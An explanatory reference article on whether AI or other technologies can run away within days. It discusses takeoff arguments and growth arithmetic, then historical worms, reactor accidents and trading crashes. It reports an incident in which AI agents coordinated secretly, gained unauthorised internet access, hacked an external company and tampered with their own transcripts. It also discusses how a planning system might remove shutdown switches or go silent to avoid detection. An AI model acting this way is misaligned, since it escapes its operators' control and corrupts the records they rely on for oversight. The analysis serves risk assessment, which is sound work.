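# Can a technology go from controllable to uncontrollable within days? How to judge claims of a sudden runaway

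## What is claimed to run away, and how fast

In technology, a runaway is growth or activity that feeds on itself and continues even though its makers want it stopped. Since the 1950s, some researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could run away. They reason that a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same, until people were no longer in control. In the fastest versions of the argument, this takes a few days. Critics reply that research, copying, and acquiring money and computers all take much longer, or that people would notice in time and step in.

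"Uncontrollable within days" can mean at least three things: that the abilities of AI jump within days from roughly human level to far above it, that a system escapes within days from the company or laboratory that operates it, or that nobody ever regains control. Each can be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Three claims in one phrase

The passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it is called takeoff, and a takeoff lasting days need not mean losing control of the AI. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an online post on how to measure takeoff speed, describes a case in which the same advances also speed up the people in charge, so that a few days hold far more human work than they would today. Such a takeoff might still be "fully controlled". The post therefore proposes measuring takeoff by the amount of useful safety work people can fit into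 it, not in days. This relies on the large assumption that the overseers speed up about as much as the AI, but it does show that a jump in ability and a loss of control are separate events.

An escape can also happen without a sudden jump in ability. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. (An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out long tasks by itself.) *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The account includes no sudden jump in ability and does not present the escape as permanent. Chan, Winter and colleagues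 expect that more capable systems might be able to form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

People could also permanently lose control of a system without a jump or an escape. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a stock-trading system with investments arranged so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it on makes them money. The system stays where its owners put it, and its general intelligence could be quite modest. The arrangement could take years to grow.

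Loss of control comes in degrees. In general, it means that nobody who wants to stop or correct a system can do so, whether temporarily or permanently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence and sorts them into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control. A 1994 notebook entry, *Potentially Runaway Technologies*, distinguishes two senses of runaway. In the strong sense, people cannot even pull the plug. In the weaker sense, they can end the activity by pulling the plug but can no longer correct it, and they lose whatever depended on the machine.

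People can observe an escape within days, but a claim that control has gone for good is a forecast about every later attempt to regain it. No evidence from the first few days could settle that forecast, so someone who claims permanent loss within days has to explain why all the later attempts would fail.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the standard statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those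 activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good attached a condition: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that people who quote the passage nearly always leave this out, along with the opening claim of Good's paper, that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good's argument reaches a conclusion about the machine's ability but leaves open whether people could control it, and on his wording they may not know until the machine tells them. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician, went further in his 1993 essay *The Coming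 Technological Singularity*. He wrote that Good had caught "the essence of the runaway", but that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's famous passage gives no duration. The closest he comes is a remark about cost, which Barrat also reprints. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That makes the gap between the two small, but it gives no estimate of how quickly anyone would cross it. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction" because, he said, international competition would keep people from preventing the machines taking over. That worry is about permanent loss, and it would hold even if the process took decades.

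It was Bostrom who put numbers on the speed, in 2014. His fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate takeoff months to years, and his slow takeoff decades or centuries. (Weeks fall between the classes.) The point of the division was practical, since the time available determines which responses are feasible. Behind it stands a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

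Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, first because the AI would attract money and attention, and later because it would pass a "crossover" point and supply most of the effort itself. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to grow much. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

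Even if every step of that argument holds, it does not show that a runaway would take only days. *Superintelligence 6* lays out the argument premise by premise and concludes that the transition would happen "within minutes to years". The post also questions the argument, mainly because high effort and low resistance before crossover need not produce an explosion. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a takeoff in hours or days absurd, arguing that science and engineering projects do not work over such short periods.

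Most current warnings are about a runaway over months. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". This definition could include days, but their worked example is slower. Using central estimates and assuming no new bottlenecks, they find that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They concede in a note that how to tell precisely when an explosion has begun is still an open problem. Many recent authors call a process of this length a "fast takeoff", while Bostrom would have called it moderate, so the term is unclear unless its user states the period.

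### Doubling, generation time and saturation

Most runaway claims assume exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. A process that doubles every day for twenty days has reached only about a thousandth of its final size after ten days, and half of its growth happens on the last day. An exponential process can therefore look harmless for most of its course, and delaying a response can make the problem much larger.

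The generation time is a different quantity, and mixing the two up leads to bad estimates. It is the time a feedback loop needs to go round once, for example from one AI model to the successor it helped to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates it with a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two stand 30 metres apart, the sound needs about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume climbs in steps of a tenth of a second. How high each step is depends on the amplifier. The doubling time combines both facts:

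$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{generation time}}{\log_2(\text{growth factor per loop})}$$

Here log₂ counts doublings, so log₂ of 4 is 2 and log₂ of 1,024 is 10. In Ord's example, doubling on every one-second loop and quadrupling on every two-second loop both give a doubling time of one second.

This formula is quite restrictive for claims about days. Suppose a loop takes 90 days, about the length of the longer training runs that Chan and colleagues mention. For something to double every day through that loop, each pass would have to multiply it by 2⁹⁰, a number with 28 digits. Growth within days therefore needs loops that take days or less, and some loops are that short. Ord's examples range from decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months, for a better way of training a model from scratch, to seconds, for an AI rewriting the software that surrounds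 it. But he expects the loops that take seconds to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the system changes, and he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero.

Growth saturates when it runs out of what it depends on. The number of machines infected by a computer worm at first doubles steadily. Once the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines, half of its attempts hit machines that are already infected, and the curve bends into an S-shape. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it can't be used to tell where the ceiling is. For AI, Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the available training data, the limits of silicon chips and the limits of the current type of algorithm. He notes that progress might stall before reaching any of them because of weaknesses in the AI that started the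 process. A ceiling could also lie far above human ability, and it protects people only if it lies below the level at which they can no longer contain the system.

### A test of growth against response

These quantities combine into a rough test, which is this reference's own arithmetic. Call the time from the first harmful act to effective containment the response time; it consists of noticing, deciding and acting. A runaway outruns control if

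$$\text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{size beyond containment}}{\text{starting size}}\right) < \text{response time}$$

"Size" can stand for copies of a program, computers under its control, money, or a measure of ability, as long as it has one stated meaning throughout the claim. The table gives the left-hand side for three amounts of growth. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings.

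| Doubling time | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |

If a quantity doubles every 8.5 seconds, as a computer worm has done, it grows a millionfold in about three minutes, too little time for people to meet and decide on a response. With a doubling time of an hour, the same increase takes most of a day, and the outcome depends on whether someone competent is awake and allowed to act. With a doubling time of a week, it takes more than four months. Anyone who claims a millionfold increase within three days is claiming a doubling time of about 3.6 hours or less, sustained throughout.

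The time to grow beyond containment depends far less on the threshold size (the columns) than on the doubling time (the rows). Being wrong by a factor of a thousand about the threshold adds or removes only ten doublings, whereas mistaking a doubling time of a day for one of an hour changes the result 24-fold. This is fortunate, because nobody knows the threshold. Whether a system needs a thousand computers or a million therefore matters less than how fast it can get more.

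The test assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time may lengthen as saturation sets in or shorten as the system improves. In the growth model of AI research that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so twenty doublings take only a little over four times as long as the first. The test also assumes that a threshold exists and depends on size, but a single stolen password might do more than a million copies. It ignores adaptation by either side, although defenders patch and disconnect, and a capable system might grow slowly on purpose to avoid notice. The test counts response time from the first harmful act, so any quiet growth before that belongs in the starting size.

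Anyone judging a claim can apply the test in five steps. The first is history, because past runaways provide measured doubling times and response times, and past false alarms show which assumptions tend to fail. The second is improvement, or how quickly AI can raise its own ability. The third is copying, which can multiply a system without making it smarter. The fourth is physical resources, because chips, electricity and factories limit both improvement and copying. The last is response time, because how fast people must respond depends on the other four.

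## Technologies that ran out of control within minutes or days

The best-measured fast runaways happened in computer networks, nuclear reactors and stock markets. Some grew too fast for anyone to respond, but in none did the growth last much longer than a day. How reassuring that is depends on what fed the growth in each case, how fast it doubled or completed each feedback loop, what it used up, what ended it, and what harm remained afterwards.

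### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Each new copy searches for more machines, so every infection can lead to others as long as vulnerable machines remain.

At six in the evening on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released the first malicious worm to cause widespread havoc. The Internet was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the first reports came at nine o'clock, and thousands of machines were infected by early the next morning. The worm kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, using up their processing time until they stopped working. At 00:34, six and a half hours after the release, a Harvard researcher posted the message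 "There may be a virus loose on the Internet".

Nobody measured how fast the Morris worm doubled, and even its final size is uncertain. The usual figure of 6,000 computers came from applying the share of machines infected at MIT to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Growing from one machine to a few thousand takes 11 or 12 doublings, so if the spread took about half a day, each doubling took roughly an hour. University programmers had repairs out by late Thursday night. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them but made it harder to get the repairs to them. By Friday evening, two days after its release, the worm had gone from most sites. It destroyed no files, but experts GAO consulted said a slightly improved version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks.

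Code Red, in July 2001, shows how much a worm's speed can depend on one detail. In the version that appeared on 12 July, every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly repeated attempts that earlier copies had already made. It spread slowly and did little damage. A week later a variant appeared in which each copy generated its own random list. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, tracked it by monitoring a large block of unused Internet addresses, where any incoming traffic was suspicious, and counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours. At its peak, the variant infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute, according to CAIDA (2001), the three researchers' Internet measurement group.

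Code Red stopped spreading that day because its author had programmed it to stop at midnight on the 20th of the month and attack the White House website instead. Restarting a machine removed the worm but not the weakness, and the worm began to spread again on 1 August, reaching about 275,000 machines by midnight. People had known of the weakness since 18 June, and Microsoft had published a repair on 26 June. Yet in the last week of July, even as the news predicted the worm's return, the share of machines with the repair grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak had started.

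SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread far faster than Code Red. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. Much of the difference arose because each copy of Code Red had to wait for a machine to answer before it went on. Slammer fitted into a single short message that needed no answer, so each copy could send messages as fast as its network connection allowed.

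At least to begin with, both worms followed the S-shaped curve of saturating growth, which mathematicians call logistic. If I is the number of infected machines, N the number of vulnerable ones, and K the number of machines that one copy infects per minute while nearly all targets are still free, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = K\,I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. As it shrinks from 1 towards 0, each copy of the worm finds new victims more slowly, even if nobody tries to stop the worm.

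For Slammer, K was about 7 per minute and N was at least 75,000. With these values and a single infected machine at the start, the equation gives 90% infection in just under two minutes. The real worm may have taken up to ten minutes, because it ran short of network capacity before it ran out of machines to infect. After about three minutes, its copies were sending a total of 55 million messages a second, and large parts of the network could carry no more. Early on, an average copy had sent about 4,000 messages a second. Divided among 75,000 machines, 55 million is only about 730 each, because later copies had to compete with earlier ones for the same connections.

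(The published 8.5 seconds seems to be one minute divided by seven, which is the time one copy needed to infect one more machine. In the continuous equation the population doubles in ln 2/K, or about 6 seconds. The 37 minutes for Code Red looks like the same conversion, and would become about 26. None of the comparisons here depends on the difference.)

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. This relieved the network, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because blocking began long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. They concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic, and CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a short comment from Princeton, reached the same conclusion. A patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months. The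 worm carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone was enough to disable cash machines, cancel flights and, according to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, the journal version by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), knock out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded a ransom. It started at about eight in the morning UTC on Friday 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined its effects on the English health service. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes how he stopped it. He came back from lunch at about half past two, British time, ran a copy of the program on a test machine, and saw it try to reach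 a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, as he had done with several thousand others over the previous year to count infections.

When Hutchins registered the address, he did not know that every copy of WannaCry shut itself down if it could reach it. For some hours nobody understood that the outbreak was over. At about half past six a colleague told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption, which caused some panic, though another researcher had just posted the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by running the program twice. Nothing happened when the address was reachable, but when he blocked it, the program encrypted his test machine. This delay probably explains why the National Audit Office dates the halt to the evening, although Hutchins had registered the address in the afternoon.

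Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the address, since researchers do this all the time, and that Hutchins was merely first. That seems right, but it was still luck that the address worked as a switch. Hutchins thought WannaCry's author had meant it to detect researchers' test machines and had designed it badly. He also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Within days a variant with a different address appeared, and the security researcher msuiche (2017) stopped it by registering that address too, which kept about 10,000 infected machines in 76 countries from spreading it further.

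The official response was slower than Hutchins's. The health service declared a major incident at 4 pm and set up a single point of coordination at 6:45 pm, almost ten hours after the worm began to spread. It had a plan for cyber attacks but had never rehearsed it locally. WannaCry locked 34 of the 80 affected hospital trusts out of their devices. The other 46 suffered disruption without reporting an infection, in many cases because they had switched off their own email and other systems as a precaution. The National Audit Office reports that NHS England, which led the response, estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Here too, warnings to install the repair had gone out in March and April.

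### Nuclear reactors and delayed neutrons

A nuclear reactor is the clearest case of a process that people can control on only one side of a threshold. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, and if k is above 1, it grows by a factor of k with each generation of neutrons. In a graphite and uranium reactor, most generations last about a thousandth of a second.

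Enrico Fermi's Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, started up on 2 December 1942 and reached a k of 1.0006. That looks harmlessly close to 1, but a thousand generations a second add up. Using the relation between generation time and doubling time, the reaction should have doubled every

$$\frac{0.001\ \text{s}}{\log_2(1.0006)} \approx 1.2\ \text{seconds}$$

and grown a millionfold in less than half a minute. It actually doubled about every two minutes, as Richard Rhodes recounts in his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986).

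The difference comes from a small minority of neutrons. About 0.65% of them do not emerge from the split itself. They come from its fragments, which decay some time later, on average after about 13 seconds. Physicists call them delayed neutrons, and they call the rest prompt. Averaged over all neutrons, the generation time is

$$0.9935 \times 0.001\ \text{s} + 0.0065 \times 13\ \text{s} \approx 0.085\ \text{seconds}$$

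which is 85 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. The doubling time rises in proportion, to about 100 seconds. (This is a rough average. A proper calculation treats several groups of fragments separately.) Fermi let the pile run for a few minutes at half a watt and then had a control rod dropped in. At two minutes per doubling, it would have needed about forty minutes to reach half a megawatt, so he had plenty of time.

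Delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only while the reaction needs them to keep going. In Chicago Pile-1, each split caused 1.0006 × 0.9935 ≈ 0.994 further splits through prompt neutrons. That is below 1, so a chain of prompt neutrons alone would have died out, and growth had to wait for the delayed neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and the delayed neutrons no longer slow it. Raising the pile's k to 1.01, an increase of less than one per cent, would have cut the doubling time several hundredfold, to a fifth of a second.

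SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, ran out of control on 3 January 1961. During maintenance, an operator pulled the central control rod out by hand by about 50 centimetres, when the job called for about 10. Nobody knows why. Investigators estimated that the power doubled roughly every three milliseconds and peaked near 20 gigawatts, in a reactor designed to produce three megawatts. The heat vaporised part of the fuel and flashed the surrounding water into steam. Because this type of reactor needs liquid water to slow its neutrons, the reaction stopped by itself a small fraction of a second after it began. All three operators died. Nobody could have responded in that time, so the only thing that could have helped was a design in which withdrawing a single rod could not cause a runaway.

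The Chernobyl accident shows that a runaway can end within seconds and still cause damage that lasts for decades. In April 1986, the power of the plant's fourth reactor surged far beyond its rated maximum within seconds, and the explosions that followed broke up the core and ended the chain reaction. Forty years later, there is still an exclusion zone around the plant.

Reactors also show a limit of the growth-against-response test, which takes the doubling time as given. A measured doubling time may depend on one slow step in the feedback loop. If a change removes the need for that step, past experience no longer shows how fast the process will grow. It therefore helps to identify the slow step in any feedback loop and check whether the loop could run without it.

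### Automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event now called the Flash Crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. In their final report, regulators traced the start to a fund using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

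This loop used up traders' willingness to buy. In the thirteen minutes to 2:45 pm, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Waiting orders to buy the largest fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

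The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, though this is hard to prove from one event. Regulators dated the rebound to the pause in slides published by the SEC (2010). The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so buyers had returned while the original seller was still active. The pause did not prevent a second collapse, in individual shares, which was only beginning at 2:45. Some of these shares traded for a cent before most prices recovered by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades, so little of the effect was permanent.

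The journalist Drum (2010) found it worrying that a single large order could cause the flash crash at faster than human speed. But the safeguard was also automatic, and it worked without anyone understanding the problem. Regulators published their explanation nearly five months later, on 30 September. In June they had already approved a wider version of the safeguard, under which every American exchange stops trading a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

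Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such brake when it switched on new software on the morning of 1 August 2012. A technician had copied the software to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the switch activated code that the firm had not used for years. The old code was meant to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when the order was complete, but it no longer received the signal to stop. According to the order that the SEC, the American stock market regulator, issued against Knight in 2013, the system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

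This comes to about 1,500 trades a second and $10 million a minute. Those rates did not grow, so there was no doubling time, and Knight's code had none of the feedback that makes a worm spread. The case belongs here because the trading continued while Knight's staff wanted it to stop. Their first attempt to stop it made things worse. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight's staff had received automatic emails pointing to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Most of the trades were not cancelled, and outside investors had to rescue the firm within days. It merged with a competitor the next year.

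### What the fast cases have in common

| Case | What fed it | Doubling time | What it used up | What ended the growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Copies finding new machines | Roughly an hour | Processing time | Disconnection and repairs | Lost working time |
| Code Red, 2001 | Copies finding new machines | 37 minutes | Vulnerable machines | Its author's timer | Weeks of repairs, a second outbreak |
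| Slammer, 2003 | Copies finding new machines | 8.5 seconds | Network capacity, then vulnerable machines | Saturation | Costs of the outages |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Copies finding new machines | No reliable figure | Vulnerable machines | A researcher registering an address | Encrypted files, cancelled appointments |
| Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Neutrons, including delayed ones | 2 minutes | Almost nothing | A control rod | Nothing |
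| SL-1, 1961 | Prompt neutrons alone | About 3 milliseconds | The reactor core | The core's destruction | Three deaths |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Selling that led to more selling | No single figure | Willingness to buy | A five-second automatic halt | Little |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Code without a stop signal | None (constant rate) | The firm's money | Staff, after 45 minutes | Loss of over $460 million |

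All of these processes used resources that were in place before the growth began. The worms found tens or hundreds of thousands of nearly identical machines with the same unrepaired weakness. The trading programs had open connections to the market and money to spend. The workers in Chicago took about two weeks to stack their graphite and uranium, and after that the reaction could double in two minutes. Nobody had to build anything during the growth phase, so the loops could be very short. A claim that something will grow enormously within days is much easier to believe if it only has to spread through existing computers than if it needs new factories.

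A worm could infect only machines that already had the weakness it exploited, so its speed was also a poor guide to how many it would infect. Slammer's infections doubled more than 200 times as fast as Code Red's, but Slammer probably infected far fewer machines because fewer were vulnerable to it.

Each runaway ended when its growth saturated, when it destroyed or exhausted what it ran on, or when a person or automatic device shut it down. But a runaway that permanently ended human control could not appear on any list of past runaways, because nobody would be left in charge to write one. We can conclude from such a list that fast runaways often end, but not how likely the next one is to end.

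A more specific objection is that none of these systems could plan or adapt, so the way they ended is weak evidence about a system that can. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* uses the Morris worm and the Flash Crash as previews of accidents with limited AI. It predicts that people will contain such accidents, "but just barely", and treats self-improving AI as a different matter. The objection is stronger for some kinds of ending than for others.

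The ability to plan helps a system least against physical limits. Planning could not have let the Slammer worm send more messages than the network could carry, or kept the SL-1 reactor's chain reaction going without water. But a system that planned could make better use of the capacity it had. Slammer's copies interfered with each other, and would have wasted fewer attempts if they had coordinated. A system that could find new weaknesses could also grow larger, because it would not depend on the one flaw its author had chosen. Its growth would still level off, but perhaps at a size that matters much more.

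The objection is strong where shutdown is concerned. Code Red stopped because its author had written in a date, and WannaCry stopped because of a check that anybody could satisfy by buying a web address. The trading programs were not designed to get around a five-second pause. A system that was trying to continue would look for such switches and remove them. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that a more sophisticated worm might have spread for ten minutes and then gone silent on more than 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. A worm called CodeRedII had already done something similar in August 2001. It installed a hidden way into each machine for later use and waited a day before it began to spread, so that the logs from the time of infection would show nothing odd.

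A person did the planning for CodeRedII, and in all the worm cases a person had to make any changes. The fast version of Code Red came a week after the slow one, and the altered WannaCry took a couple of days, during which defenders were learning too. A system that could rewrite its own methods might adapt in hours or less, and in the 2026 incidents AI agents did change their methods without waiting for a person. But such a system would also have to take its abilities with it as it spread, and the files of a large AI model can run to hundreds of billions of bytes, compared with 376 bytes for Slammer.

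## Feared runaways that did not happen, and escapes that took years

Computer worms, reactors and trading programs have run away, but other feared runaways never happened. Physicists once worried that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, biologists that an engineered microbe would start an epidemic, and engineers that self-copying machines would eat every living thing on Earth. Whether these cases are a reason to doubt other fears of sudden runaways depends on why each fear came to nothing, because experts can dismiss a danger on good grounds or get lucky. A runaway can also be slow and still defeat every attempt to stop it, as the spread of rabbits in Australia did.

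### Igniting the atmosphere

Light atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who soon afterwards led the theorists at Los Alamos, did not believe it "from the first minute". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In public, however, Bethe (1946) called the worry "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

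Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed case in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Their method was to compare two rates. Fusion adds energy to a hot region of air, while the electrons in that region lose energy as radiation. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the surroundings. The reaction dies out if

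$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy radiated away}}{\text{energy released by fusion}} > 1$$

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stayed where the fusion happened. They also assumed that each nucleus had an effective size of two barns (the unit physicists use for this), about 16 times the highest value measured at the time for other particles hitting nitrogen.

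Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The report's abstract, partly reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this "the only disquieting feature".

Two further obstacles made the margin wider than 1.6. First, a small hot spot could not sustain the reaction, because the particles it produced would fly out of it. The paper estimates that the smallest workable region would be 57 metres in radius. By its figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Second, even with a bomb that large, light inside the fireball would collide with hot electrons and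 carry off extra energy as it left. The abstract says this effect, called Compton scattering, provides "a further safety factor", a phrase also quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and little of it rested on experiment. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that igniting the oceans would require seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb yielding 20 million megatons. This margin is more convincing than the earlier paper's safety factor of 1.6, because it shows how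 far real conditions are from the nearest ones in which the oceans would ignite.

### The error in Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which they counted on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, and each split yielded tritium and a spare neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

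Bravo was not a runaway, because the reaction stopped once the fuel had burned or flown apart. But it shows that skilled weapons physicists could still be wrong by a factor of 2.5 eight years after the ignition report, whose calculated safety margin was only 1.6. The comparison is loose, because one number describes a bomb's yield and the other a ratio of rates at one temperature, but it suggests that a margin of 1.6 would be thin if it were the only protection. The ignition result could survive an error of this size because the report also used pessimistic inputs, and because no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest. An overlooked reaction would also have affected the result less, because the report already assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than the evidence suggested. It also considered whether hydrogen from clouds of steam over the ocean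 could increase the danger.

### Engineered bacteria and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. One early plan, by Paul Berg, was to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

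About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They could not calculate the risk because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium would survive outside the laboratory or pass on its new genes. They agreed that most experiments could resume under containment that matched the suspected danger, which included using weakened bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules in 1976.

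Experiments then settled much of the question. Researchers swallowed the standard laboratory strain, which had been kept in dishes since 1922, and found that it soon disappeared from the gut. In 1979 Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin reported that they had tested the original worry directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The Institutes relaxed the rules in stages. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

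Watson was right about the danger of those experiments, but nobody knew that in 1974. The pause delayed researchers somewhat and gave them the measurements that later justified going ahead. Those measurements cover one crippled strain and certain kinds of genes, so they do not show that every engineered organism is safe.

### Self-copying machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of bacteria that would build copies of themselves from whatever they found. He warned that they could spread "like blowing pollen" and reduce the living world to dust "in a matter of days". The scenario became known as grey goo.

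Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tested the warning with calculations. He estimated that the simplest workable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited food and energy, a single machine's descendants could convert all living matter into more machines in about two hours. He then considered what would slow them down.

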